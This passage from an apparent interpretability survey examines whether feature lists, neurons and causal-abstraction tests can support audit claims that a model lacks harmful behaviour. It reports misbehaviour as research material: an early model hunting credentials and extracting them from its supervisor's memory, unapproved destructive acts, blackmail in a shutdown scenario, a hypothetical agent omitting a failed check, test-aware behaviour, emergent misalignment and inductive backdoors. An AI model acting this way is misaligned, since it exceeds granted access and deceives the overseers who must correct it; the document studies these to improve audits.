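These lists also describe only one place, halfway through the model. The reconstructions there explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent may correspond to nothing on the list. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) reports that when researchers replaced a language model's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from one of the best SAEs then available, the model usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, though this comparison is a rough extrapolation. More importantly for an audit, Bushnaq adds that an SAE that captured only half of the features, or a tenth of them, might still raise the prediction error only slightly.

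*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* supports this with tests on synthetic data, where the experimenters know the true features. Three of the four leading SAE designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. Real models may be easier or harder than the synthetic ones, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that a list of features is nearly complete.

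Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count safety-relevant features more directly in *Safe-SAIL*. They trained SAEs on one layer of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, using text about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, and then counted the features that concerned those subjects. Every SAE had 20,480 slots, and the SAEs differed mainly in how many features each could use per token.

| Features allowed per token | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
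|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with by far the best reconstruction yielded no safety-related features. An auditor who chose it for that reason would have found no features for violence, even though the model clearly represents it.

Even the random seed used to start training changes the list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of features recurred across seeds. The older design, which uses the loss given above, produced more consistent features across seeds than the newer TopK design, which directly fixes the number of active features.

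Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second. Applied to SAEs, this method would take a 30 percent overlap between two lists of features to mean that each list held about 30 percent of the true features. That inference requires each list to be a random sample from a fixed set. The samples aren't random, because Barez and colleagues report that common, clear features tend to recur while rare ones vary. The estimate would therefore be too high for rare features, which are the ones an auditor is most worried about. There may also be no fixed set. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, without assuming that the list is exhaustive or that the model "truly" uses them.

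A feature on the list can also fail to work as a detector. A July 2026 audit on synthetic data used ablation and steering to test learned features whose directions closely matched true ones. In a well-trained sparse autoencoder (SAE), 9 percent of the matches were causally inert, meaning the learned feature never activated when the true one was present. The share was 77 percent in a degraded SAE and 14 percent in a small trial on a production SAE.

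Barez and colleagues describe a related fault, *absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature activates instead. A feature for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" if the SAE has a separate feature for that word. Similarly, a general deception feature might not activate on a kind of deception that has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues showed that when their chosen features were strongly active, the concept was nearly always present. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present, and a claim of absence depends on that reliability.

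*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes this asymmetry in general terms. If an instrument that reads a model's internal representations gives different readings for two situations, the model must represent them differently. If the readings are the same, the model may still represent the situations differently, unless the instrument captures everything in the representation. An SAE loses whatever its reconstruction omits.

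One possible solution is to change the model. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalizing the activations, but the networks performed worse. Barez and colleagues describe newer work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE and keeps the feature directions at right angles, so that each activation has only one description. The resulting list applies to the altered model, so it helps only if the developer is willing to deploy that model.

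### Known dangers and simple probes

A complete list should at least include the dangers that people already know how to recognise. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They tried their detectors on jailbreaks that had not been used in training. They had expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to do well on these, since it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The SAE classifiers did worse than ordinary linear probes on the raw activations, which performed almost perfectly.

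This is a particular problem for the enumeration argument. The probe's success shows that the activations contained information about harmful intent, and that a single direction was enough to extract it. The SAE divided the same activations into features, but no small set of those features detected harmful intent as well as the probe did.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) under conditions that might favour them: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. SAEs outperformed simple methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods gave no consistent improvement over that set alone. SAEs also showed promise for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

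All these experiments tested concepts that already had labelled examples. The results are good evidence against relying on current SAE lists, but linear probes can't fully replace a list, because they can't search for a danger that nobody has named. Finding such dangers was a major reason for wanting a list.

### Neurons as a ready-made list

The return to neurons in 2026 removes several of these problems. Qwen3-32B, the open model behind Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, has 64 layers of 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 1.6 million in total. Listing them requires no additional training, so the list doesn't vary with a random seed. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, whereas circuits built from SAE features must include error terms that, as Arora and colleagues point out, nobody can interpret.

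Arora and colleagues also show that researchers can trace a circuit in these units, which the corrected claim about X, Y and Z requires. They mainly studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether the model prefers "like" or "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They ranked neurons by estimated influence, then set all but the top-ranked ones to their average values to test whether those neurons could produce the behaviour alone. In a second test, they disabled the chosen neurons to see whether the rest of the model could still produce it. About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly. The second test is more useful for a claim of absence because it can reveal a backup route. But the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for and had 300 matched pairs of sentences to help them find the circuit, while an auditor looking for an unknown form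 of deception has neither.

Cammarata counts two units per neuron, which gives the model 3.3 million units. An estimated 7 percent of these have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The units not yet understood number roughly 65,000 to 130,000, enough for several hundred circuits the size of the one that handles subject-verb agreement. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an older image model, gave less complete explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata attributes similar problems in another image model of that era to flaws in early designs, so the AlexNet result may have little bearing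 on current language models.

A neuron with a good label can still do something the label omits. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and a judge model using a description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When they disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage. These are strong results for ordinary use, but one of their Colorado neurons has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A label that read only "Colorado" would omit that mode and still be right almost all the time.

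Average prediction error won't expose such cases. If a mechanism matters on one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 10 units, the average loss rises by 0.00001. Tigges and colleagues could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is useful to an auditor, and it shows that even a very large collection leaves part of a neuron's range unseen. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to this work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate problems in unexpected situations.

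A dangerous ability may not be located in any one neuron either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword and similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, which is evidence that they can be used to show that something is present.

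So part of the argument holds when the units are a known set, such as a model's neurons. Neurons are much easier to interpret than weights, and an auditor can count the ones that still lack an explanation, which is impossible for features that an SAE never learned. But the auditor still can't show that a description covers everything a neuron does on every input, and a list of MLP neurons leaves out the attention heads.

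Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the larger project. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that over the past year the team had turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

### Stating coverage with a claim of absence

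A partial search can mislead. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, a team examines 30 percent of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit, but there may be one in the other 70 percent. They recommend that every result state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations the team examined, which tools it used, and what those tools are likely to miss. A team might report that it found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10 percent of attribution scores (estimates of how much each part contributes to the output), but it should not report that no such circuit exists.

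The hypothetical depends on being able to measure the 30 percent, and for an SAE it isn't clear what that would be a percentage of. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance at one point in the network, and about 35 percent of its features activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Any of these figures alone would give a misleading idea of how much was searched. A fair claim of absence would have to say something like: "We found no feature with a description related to sabotage among the about 12 million that activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, halfway through the model, using an SAE that explained at least 65 percent of the variance there." If the team had examined only the thousand features that looked most relevant, it would have to say that too, since Barez and colleagues point out that features with harmless descriptions can still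 contribute to deception.

Such a claim describes the SAE, and it describes the model only to the extent that the SAE copies the model's computation. Barez and colleagues therefore want behavioural and adversarial tests alongside it, and formal verification where possible. They also list recall, the share of real problems that a method finds, as a priority for audits. A team could estimate recall by searching in the same way for things the model certainly represents, such as harmful intent in a user's prompt, and publish the number of misses next to the claim.

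## Can harmful behaviour come from features that each look harmless?

Features can produce harm together even if each one passes the natural checks, which are to read its label and to ablate it to see whether the model behaves differently. An auditor who checks features one at a time could therefore miss the harm, even with a complete and correctly labelled list. One reader of the ASL-4 sketch suspected this, and simple arithmetic shows two ways it could happen.

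### Sums and conjunctions

Suppose a model might delete a log file that its user wants to keep. If the probability of deletion is p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Say the log-odds start at −5, a probability of 0.7 percent, and 200 active features each add 0.05. Together the features add 10, which raises the log-odds to 5 and the probability to 99.3 percent.

| Features ablated | Log-odds | Chance of deletion |
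|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.33% |
| 1 | 4.95 | 99.30% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | −5 | 0.7% |

Ablating any one feature lowers the probability by about 0.03 percentage points. To measure this by running the model and counting deletions, the auditor would need about 470,000 runs with the feature and as many without it before the expected drop was twice its standard error. The effect is much easier to see in log-odds, where each feature accounts for the same 0.05. The auditor can calculate the log-odds directly from the model's output when the act depends on a single token, but this is rarely possible for a task with hundreds of steps.

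If the 200 features simply add up, a coarse description can also capture their combined effect well. Their total is then a direction in the activations, and a probe trained on examples of deletions could find that direction without identifying any of the individual features. This may be part of why linear probes detected harmful intent better than small sets of SAE features in Google DeepMind's tests.

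A different problem arises when a harmful behaviour depends on two features being active together. Suppose the model deletes a log file only when "the task has failed" and "this is the only record of what happened" are both active. Both features also have many ordinary uses. Ablating either one just before a deletion prevents the deletion, so an auditor can detect each feature's role by ablating it alone, but only on inputs where both are active. An auditor who has never seen the model delete a log has no such input, and would have little reason, from the labels, to try this pair.

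A dictionary of 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, contains about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs of features. At a million tests per second, testing every pair would take 18 years, and testing every group of three would take about 200 million years. Leaving out the dead features would reduce these times to about two years and nine million years. The toy chemistry model also contains a conjunction, but one of its features represents being in a test, and an auditor would probably examine that feature early.

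### Deception without a deception feature

Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that AI developers had largely overlooked a problem of this kind. It seemed to him that some researchers at large labs were suggesting that simply training an AI not to deceive had a decent chance of working. Soares thinks this idea rests on a misunderstanding of where deception comes from. Misleading people is often useful for getting something done, so a system that is good at finding ways to get things done will tend to find deception too, even if no part of it is devoted to deceiving.

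Suppose an agent has learned to drop any plan it recognises as misleading its operators. It has also learned to try another route when one is blocked, to predict how people will react, and to keep reports short. Halfway through a job, a check fails. The agent predicts that the operators will stop the job if they read about the failure, looks for a way to continue, and settles on a shorter report that leaves the failure out. Developers wanted all of these skills, and training them away would make the agent worse at almost everything.

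*Thoughts on solving deep deception* describes a related case from digital evolution, in which computer programs copy themselves and mutate. A researcher tested the programs in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves too fast. The programs evolved to stop copying during the test, without any plan to fool anyone, and the essay attributes the deception more to the environment and its overseer than to the programs. The researcher finally solved the problem by watching for the unwanted behaviour itself and stopping it when it began. The case supports Soares less than it seems to, though, because a program that behaves differently in a test must contain something that responds to the test, and someone reading its code could in principle find that.

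One critic objected that Soares's argument assumes the AI applies all its intelligence to the task while a separate rule forbids deception. If training instead produced a desire for honesty that the AI endorsed as its own, the critic argued, the AI would use the same intelligence to stay honest. The critic didn't know whether rewarding helpful motives and punishing deceptive ones would produce such a desire. Another critic argued that developers who could reliably steer an AI's objectives, and had good objectives to give it, would not need to address deception separately.

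Soares might not disagree with that last point, since *Deep Deceptiveness* presents deception mainly as an example of broader issues. But its argument implies that a model will sometimes mislead people while no feature related to deception or wrongdoing is active, and an auditor can look for such cases.

### What was active when Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a study of early versions of the model that misbehaved more than the final one. The researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a cryptographic signature. When the model reported that it lacked the credentials, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them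 from the memory of a running process that supervised it.

Several of the active features related to ordinary persistence. One fired after each error in a series, and features for "fallback method" and "changing approach" were active with it as the model escalated. These features are desirable in a programming assistant. But features for security risks and unsafe code were also active, so a monitor that looked for suspicious features could have flagged the session. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. This speculation fits Soares's account of where such acts come from, but the active security features do not fit the prediction that no suspicious feature would be active.

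The natural next experiment is to amplify and suppress the suspicious feature. When Templeton and colleagues set an unsafe-code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its observed maximum, the model wrote a buffer overflow, a classic security bug, which it did not do without the change. In Mythos Preview, however, strongly amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the credential search less common, because the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also made the search less common, because the model didn't consider looking in the supervising process and worked on the task by ordinary means.

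According to Anthropic, such features represent both the forbidden act and a negative attitude towards it. Amplifying one slightly can make the idea of the act more salient, while amplifying it strongly triggers a refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification did increase the misbehaviour, and higher strengths mostly produced refusals. An auditor who tried only one strength could conclude that a feature promotes harm when it mostly prevents it, or the reverse.

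Anthropic's experiments on destructive acts show a more serious problem with screening features by label. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. They cut each transcript just before the act, then let the model continue while they added different directions to its activations. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased the rate of destructive acts, while directions for frustration, paranoia, and traits like "cautious" and "perfectionist" reduced it.

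The peaceful directions also made the model less likely to stop and think before acting, which probably explains much of the effect. Even without steering, positive emotions tended to be more active and negative ones less active before destructive acts than in similar sessions where the model paused to think. The researchers chose which directions to test and studied an early version of the model, so the result may not generalise. Still, an auditor would be unlikely to list "peaceful" as a feature of high concern.

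Removing a suspicious-sounding direction can make behaviour worse. The researchers inhibited directions representing being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when unobserved. In automated audits, this moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with human misuse. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. One explanation is that the model had behaved better partly because it took the audit for a test. If so, inhibiting these directions gives a more accurate picture of the model, but a developer who deleted them from the deployed model as a precaution would have made it less safe.

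Anthropic found that a feature's effects often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. A screening result from one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next. Researchers had trouble tracing changes in behaviour to particular features, but could sometimes trace them to training data that had rewarded very similar actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that the newer model still sometimes takes reckless actions while representing them internally as transgressive.

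### Features that only look alike

A feature's label usually summarises what activates it, and may be a poor guide to what the feature does. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give the example of a prompt that asks for the colour of grass and activates two features with near-identical descriptions, both about green. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing. The second feature connects to later features that write colours as numerical codes for web pages. When the prompt asks for the code for green instead, inhibiting this second feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

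They then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the later features that each candidate connects to and the words it directly promotes improved the score to 0.355. Even that result is poor, although the test was small and deliberately hard.

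The same method helped with a more serious case. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to commit blackmail in a well-known test scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one of them made the model commit blackmail when amplified. Its connections suggested that it represented acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing it. A monitor that treated all these features alike would raise false alarms when people write about despair.

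### Broad misbehaviour with a compact cause

Not every broad disposition is spread over hundreds of features. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 after training models to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, some of the models gave malicious advice or argued that AI should rule over humans.

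Later that year, OpenAI researchers compared SAE features before and after this kind of training. They found "persona" features, including one most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Amplifying that feature produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced them. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes features in Llama and Qwen models that become more active in the misaligned versions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a single direction from one misaligned model and found that removing it also reduced misalignment in models trained on different harmful data.

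These findings are compatible with the sum. Suppose an early persona feature activates all 200 features that favour deletion. Each still contributes only 0.05, but ablating the persona feature removes all 200 contributions and lowers the probability of deletion from 99.3 percent back to 0.7 percent. Screening single features can work well when the behaviour passes through a bottleneck like this one, even if most of the features after it look harmless.

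How often such a bottleneck exists is less clear. Many studies measure emergent misalignment by having another model score each answer from 0 to 100. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows the usual practice of counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 training datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Intervening on a direction might therefore lower the overall rate but leave one of the eight behaviours unchanged.

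*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions the phenomenon more directly. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of the change. These findings don't refute the steering results, since an intervention can work in the models it was tested on even if they don't all share one cause. But they do make it risky to base a safety case on a universal "misalignment feature".

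### Harmless facts that add up

Training examples that are each harmless can also produce harmful behaviour in combination. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), researchers trained a model on individually harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner's music, none of which identified him on its own. The model took on a Hitler persona and gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects.

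Weak clues that each look harmless could together identify a target. If a fact is true of the target and of one in five other people, it raises the odds in favour of the target fivefold. Ten such facts, if independent, raise the odds by a factor of almost ten million. In log-odds, each fact adds about 1.6. A filter that checks whether each training example is harmful would approve all ten.

The same researchers built a backdoor that relies on a similar inference. They trained a model to act like the benevolent Terminator of the later films, then told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, in which the Terminator is a killer. The model turned malevolent, although the training data contained neither that trigger nor the bad behaviour. An auditor who examined the persona and the date separately would not find either one dangerous.

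However, a data filter and a feature screen may fail in different cases. Once a model has inferred that the facts describe Hitler, it may represent him with one feature, and an auditor could notice that feature being active when it shouldn't be. The backdoor is harder to detect this way, because the benevolent persona is active until someone mentions 1984.

### How to test features in groups

Screening single features is most useful when an auditor already has examples of the behaviour and the behaviour depends on a bottleneck. Even then, the auditor needs to try several strengths, and success with one feature doesn't rule out other routes, as *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes. If the behaviour is more distributed, the auditor has to change features together and compare the result with the effects of changing them separately. Two features are enough to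 show the difference. The numbers below are falls in log-odds when an auditor ablates features A and B during the act.

| How the features work | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The act needs both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last row covers the case where one feature backs up another. Barez and colleagues warn that an audit could declare a deception circuit removed when a backup pathway has emerged after the removal. Ablating one feature at a time can't reveal two features that back each other up, even on an input where the model misbehaves.

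In the example with 200 features, the effects add up exactly in log-odds, so the features do not interact. They appear to interact strongly when the effects are measured in probability, because ablating 100 of them one at a time lowers the probability by a total of about 3.4 percentage points, while ablating them together lowers it by about 49.

Choosing the groups is the harder problem. An auditor who has one example of the misbehaviour can restrict the search to features that were active at the time. If there were 300, they would form 44,850 pairs, few enough to test. Features that feed the same later features also make natural groups, as in Goel and colleagues' method. The auditor would also have to ablate random groups of the same size for comparison, since removing 100 features might stop a deletion by making the model incompetent. Changing even a few features can have side effects.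 Amplifying refusal features in a small model, Phi-3 Mini, made it refuse more unsafe requests, but it also refused more safe ones and performed worse overall.

Without an example of a harmful conjunction, an auditor cannot feasibly test every pair of features. Activating 20 of the 34 million features at a time covers only 190 pairs per test, so covering them all would take at least three trillion tests. Activating a random half of the features each time would need far fewer tests. Any given pair has a one in four chance of being in that half, so about 130 tests would give a 95 percent chance of including every pair at least once. But the model would not work with 17 million features activated at once. When Anthropic inhibited its test-awareness directions, changes of about a tenth of the typical size of the activations were already close to the limit beyond which the model's output degenerated.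 Auditors therefore depend on behavioural testing to produce the first example of a conjunction that nobody has seen in action.

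## When do a few high-level variables predict behaviour on new inputs?

An auditor who already has an example of a harmful act can guess at a short account of the behaviour, such as "the model gets chemistry questions wrong when it classifies the setting as a test", and then check whether the network works that way, instead of working upwards from features. *Causal abstraction* is the formal version of this check. An account that passes might also predict what the model will do on new questions.

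### Swapping one variable between two runs

The auditor first writes the account as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For the toy chemistry model, the variables are C, T and the answer, and the rule is that the answer is wrong if C and T are both true.

The next step is to map the network's states to those variables. In the toy model, T is 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂, which equals 1 in the two rows of the original table where the model classifies the setting as a test and 0 in the other two. C is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. The map has to be fairly simple, because a map of unlimited complexity can make almost any account pass.

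The test is a form of patching called an *interchange intervention*. The auditor runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies the value of one variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. The auditor then makes the same swap in the small causal model. Suppose the base is an everyday chemistry question, with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, and the source is a history question in a test, with activations of 0.8 and −0.6. Copying T from the source changes the base activations to 1.4 and 0.2, the neuron fires, and the network gives the wrong answer. The account predicts this, because T is now true and the question is still about chemistry.

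Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the ideal case as one where the two levels agree for every intervention the map covers:

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

Here L is the network, H is the small causal model, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on H, and τ translates the network's state into H's variables. Real networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers usually report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and H give the same answer. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is simply H's accuracy at predicting the network's outputs.

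### Sixteen swaps in the toy model

The toy model has four types of input, so there are 16 ways to choose a base and a source. After T is swapped, the network's answer depends only on T in the source and C in the base, so the 16 pairs fall into four groups of four. The table compares the true account with a coarser one, "it is wrong whenever it takes the setting to be a test".

| T of the source | C of the base | Pairs | Network's answer | Prediction of "wrong if T and C" | Prediction of "wrong if T" |
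|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4 | right | right | right |
| no | yes | 4 | right | right | right |
| yes | no | 4 | right | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Score** | | | | **16 of 16** | **12 of 16** |

The rival account's score of 75 percent is no better than the score from predicting that the model never makes an error. Only four of the 16 swaps produce an error, so that prediction is right for the other 12. A score means little until the auditor has compared it with what an empty account like this would get.

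The rival can also score much higher than 75 percent if the auditor chooses the inputs badly. It fails only when the source is a test and the base is not about chemistry. If a fraction t of the sources are tests, a fraction q of the bases are about chemistry, and the auditor pairs them at random, the rival scores 1 − t(1 − q). An auditor worried about chemistry might well use only chemistry questions as bases. Then q is 1, the rival scores 100 percent, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model fails tests in every subject. The rival also scores high when tests are rare, reaching 99.5 percent with t at 0.01 and q at 0.5.

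Even the true account has been checked only on the inputs used to score it. Suppose we add a fifth type of input, the very dense chemistry question that causes an error with no sign of a test. There are now 25 pairs, and "T and C" is wrong for the three in which the dense question is the base and the source is not a test. Its score falls to 88 percent, and none of the first 16 swaps revealed the problem.

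*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects instead that the measure compares only final outputs and ignores the small model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Two different accounts can therefore get the same score. For example, "it fails chemistry tests on purpose to look weak" and "it learned wrong answers to exam-style chemistry questions" both predict an error when T and C are true, so swapping T cannot distinguish them.

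### Finding a variable that is spread over many neurons

A probe on a₁ alone detects tests in all four rows of the toy model's table, so an auditor might reasonably take a₁ to be T. If the auditor then swaps the whole of a₁ instead of the test direction, the true account scores only 12 out of 16, the same as the coarse rival, because the auditor has mapped T to the wrong variable in the model.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method of searching for the right map. DAS rotates the activations of both runs onto a new set of axes, copies a chosen number of coordinates from the source run to the base run, rotates the result back, and continues the base run. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs after these swaps match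 the account's predictions as closely as possible. The network's weights and the account stay fixed. In the toy model, rotating the axes by about 37 degrees aligns one of them with the test feature and raises the true account's score from 12 to 16.

The paper's example is a tiny network that computes "p and q" without error. Each of its two hidden units holds a mixture of p and q, so copying one unit's value from one input to another does not transfer p or q alone. Suppose only q is true in the base input and both are true in the source input. Copying p across should make the answer true, but copying the unit that seems to store p gives an output of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as false. A rotation of 20 degrees separates p from q. An auditor who tested only the individual units would therefore reject a correct account of the network.

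DAS also worked on trained networks. One network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched, and DAS found a variable for each pair's comparison with 100 percent accuracy. In another task, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS again reached 100 percent, this time for a variable meaning "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that the directions DAS had found contained the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them, so the perfect score did not establish how detailed the network's stored information was.

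The original method also requires the researcher to choose how many dimensions a variable takes up, which is hard to guess in a large model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, describes a version that learns this number during the search. Because the search is optimised to make the account succeed, the resulting score is good evidence only on pairs that were not used in training.

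### Predicting errors on changed inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables found in this way help predict a model's behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find them. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and tried to predict whether each of its answers would be correct.

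The researchers used five tasks. In the names task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went shopping, then John handed a drink to" with "Mary". In the price task, it judges whether an item costs between two given amounts. The other three were factual recall, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and following an instruction. The researchers then changed the inputs in ways that should not affect how a model solves the task, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs. They chose changes that made the model less accurate.

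The standard prediction methods they compared include confidence scores, which are based on the probability the model gives to its own output, and correctness probes, which are classifiers trained on activations from right and wrong answers. Their best new method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies the value of a causal variable from the model's run on the new input into its runs on several familiar inputs. In the names task, that variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. If its value for the new sentence is "second", copying it should make the model give the second name in each familiar sentence. The more reliably this happens, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new sentence is correct.

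Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table covers six of the ten changes.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Best confidence score | Probe on last token of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
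| Names, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction, longer input | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Instruction, rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On unchanged inputs, the same probes scored 0.955 on the price task and 0.940 on the instruction task, slightly better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907 and 0.919. An auditor who compared the methods only on unchanged inputs would therefore have picked the probes, which failed worst when the inputs changed. When the researchers rephrased the names task, the probe scored 0.444, worse than guessing. Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes.

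The toy model suggests why. If every test in the training data opens with the words "Exam question", a probe could learn to predict errors from those words, from T, or from both. When a test opens differently, the probe can no longer use those words, but the neuron still adds the same two features with the same weights.

Part of the advantage comes from examining the right location. With names in a new language, a probe trained at the location of the causal variable scored 0.806, compared with 0.607 for the one trained on the last token. But 0.806 is still far below 0.997, probably because a probe can pick up accidental patterns even at the right location.

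The advantage was small for exam questions, and on unchanged ones the confidence score did slightly better. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions about international law and abstract algebra share little except the multiple-choice format, so the variables they identified covered only a small part of what the model does. They also found that high interchange intervention accuracy does not guarantee good predictions. Some variables in early layers passed nearly every swap but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. An auditor could verify such a variable and still miss a failure in a later step.

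These results are encouraging for audits, but harmful behaviour would be harder to detect. Half the answers in each test set were wrong by design, whereas a model's harmful acts should be rare. An auditor also has to run the model on a new input before reading the variable, so the method can flag a suspicious answer but can't predict which future questions will make T true. The claim "It would never get chemistry wrong in everyday use" depends on that prediction, and the rule "wrong if T and C" doesn't specify what makes T true.

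### When the model has several strategies

An account can also fail on new inputs because the model solves them by another method. To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect Ann with pie. Earlier studies of lists with two or three such pairs found strong evidence that models do this by position, first working out that pie is in the second pair and then fetching the name from that pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this account on lists of 20 pairs.

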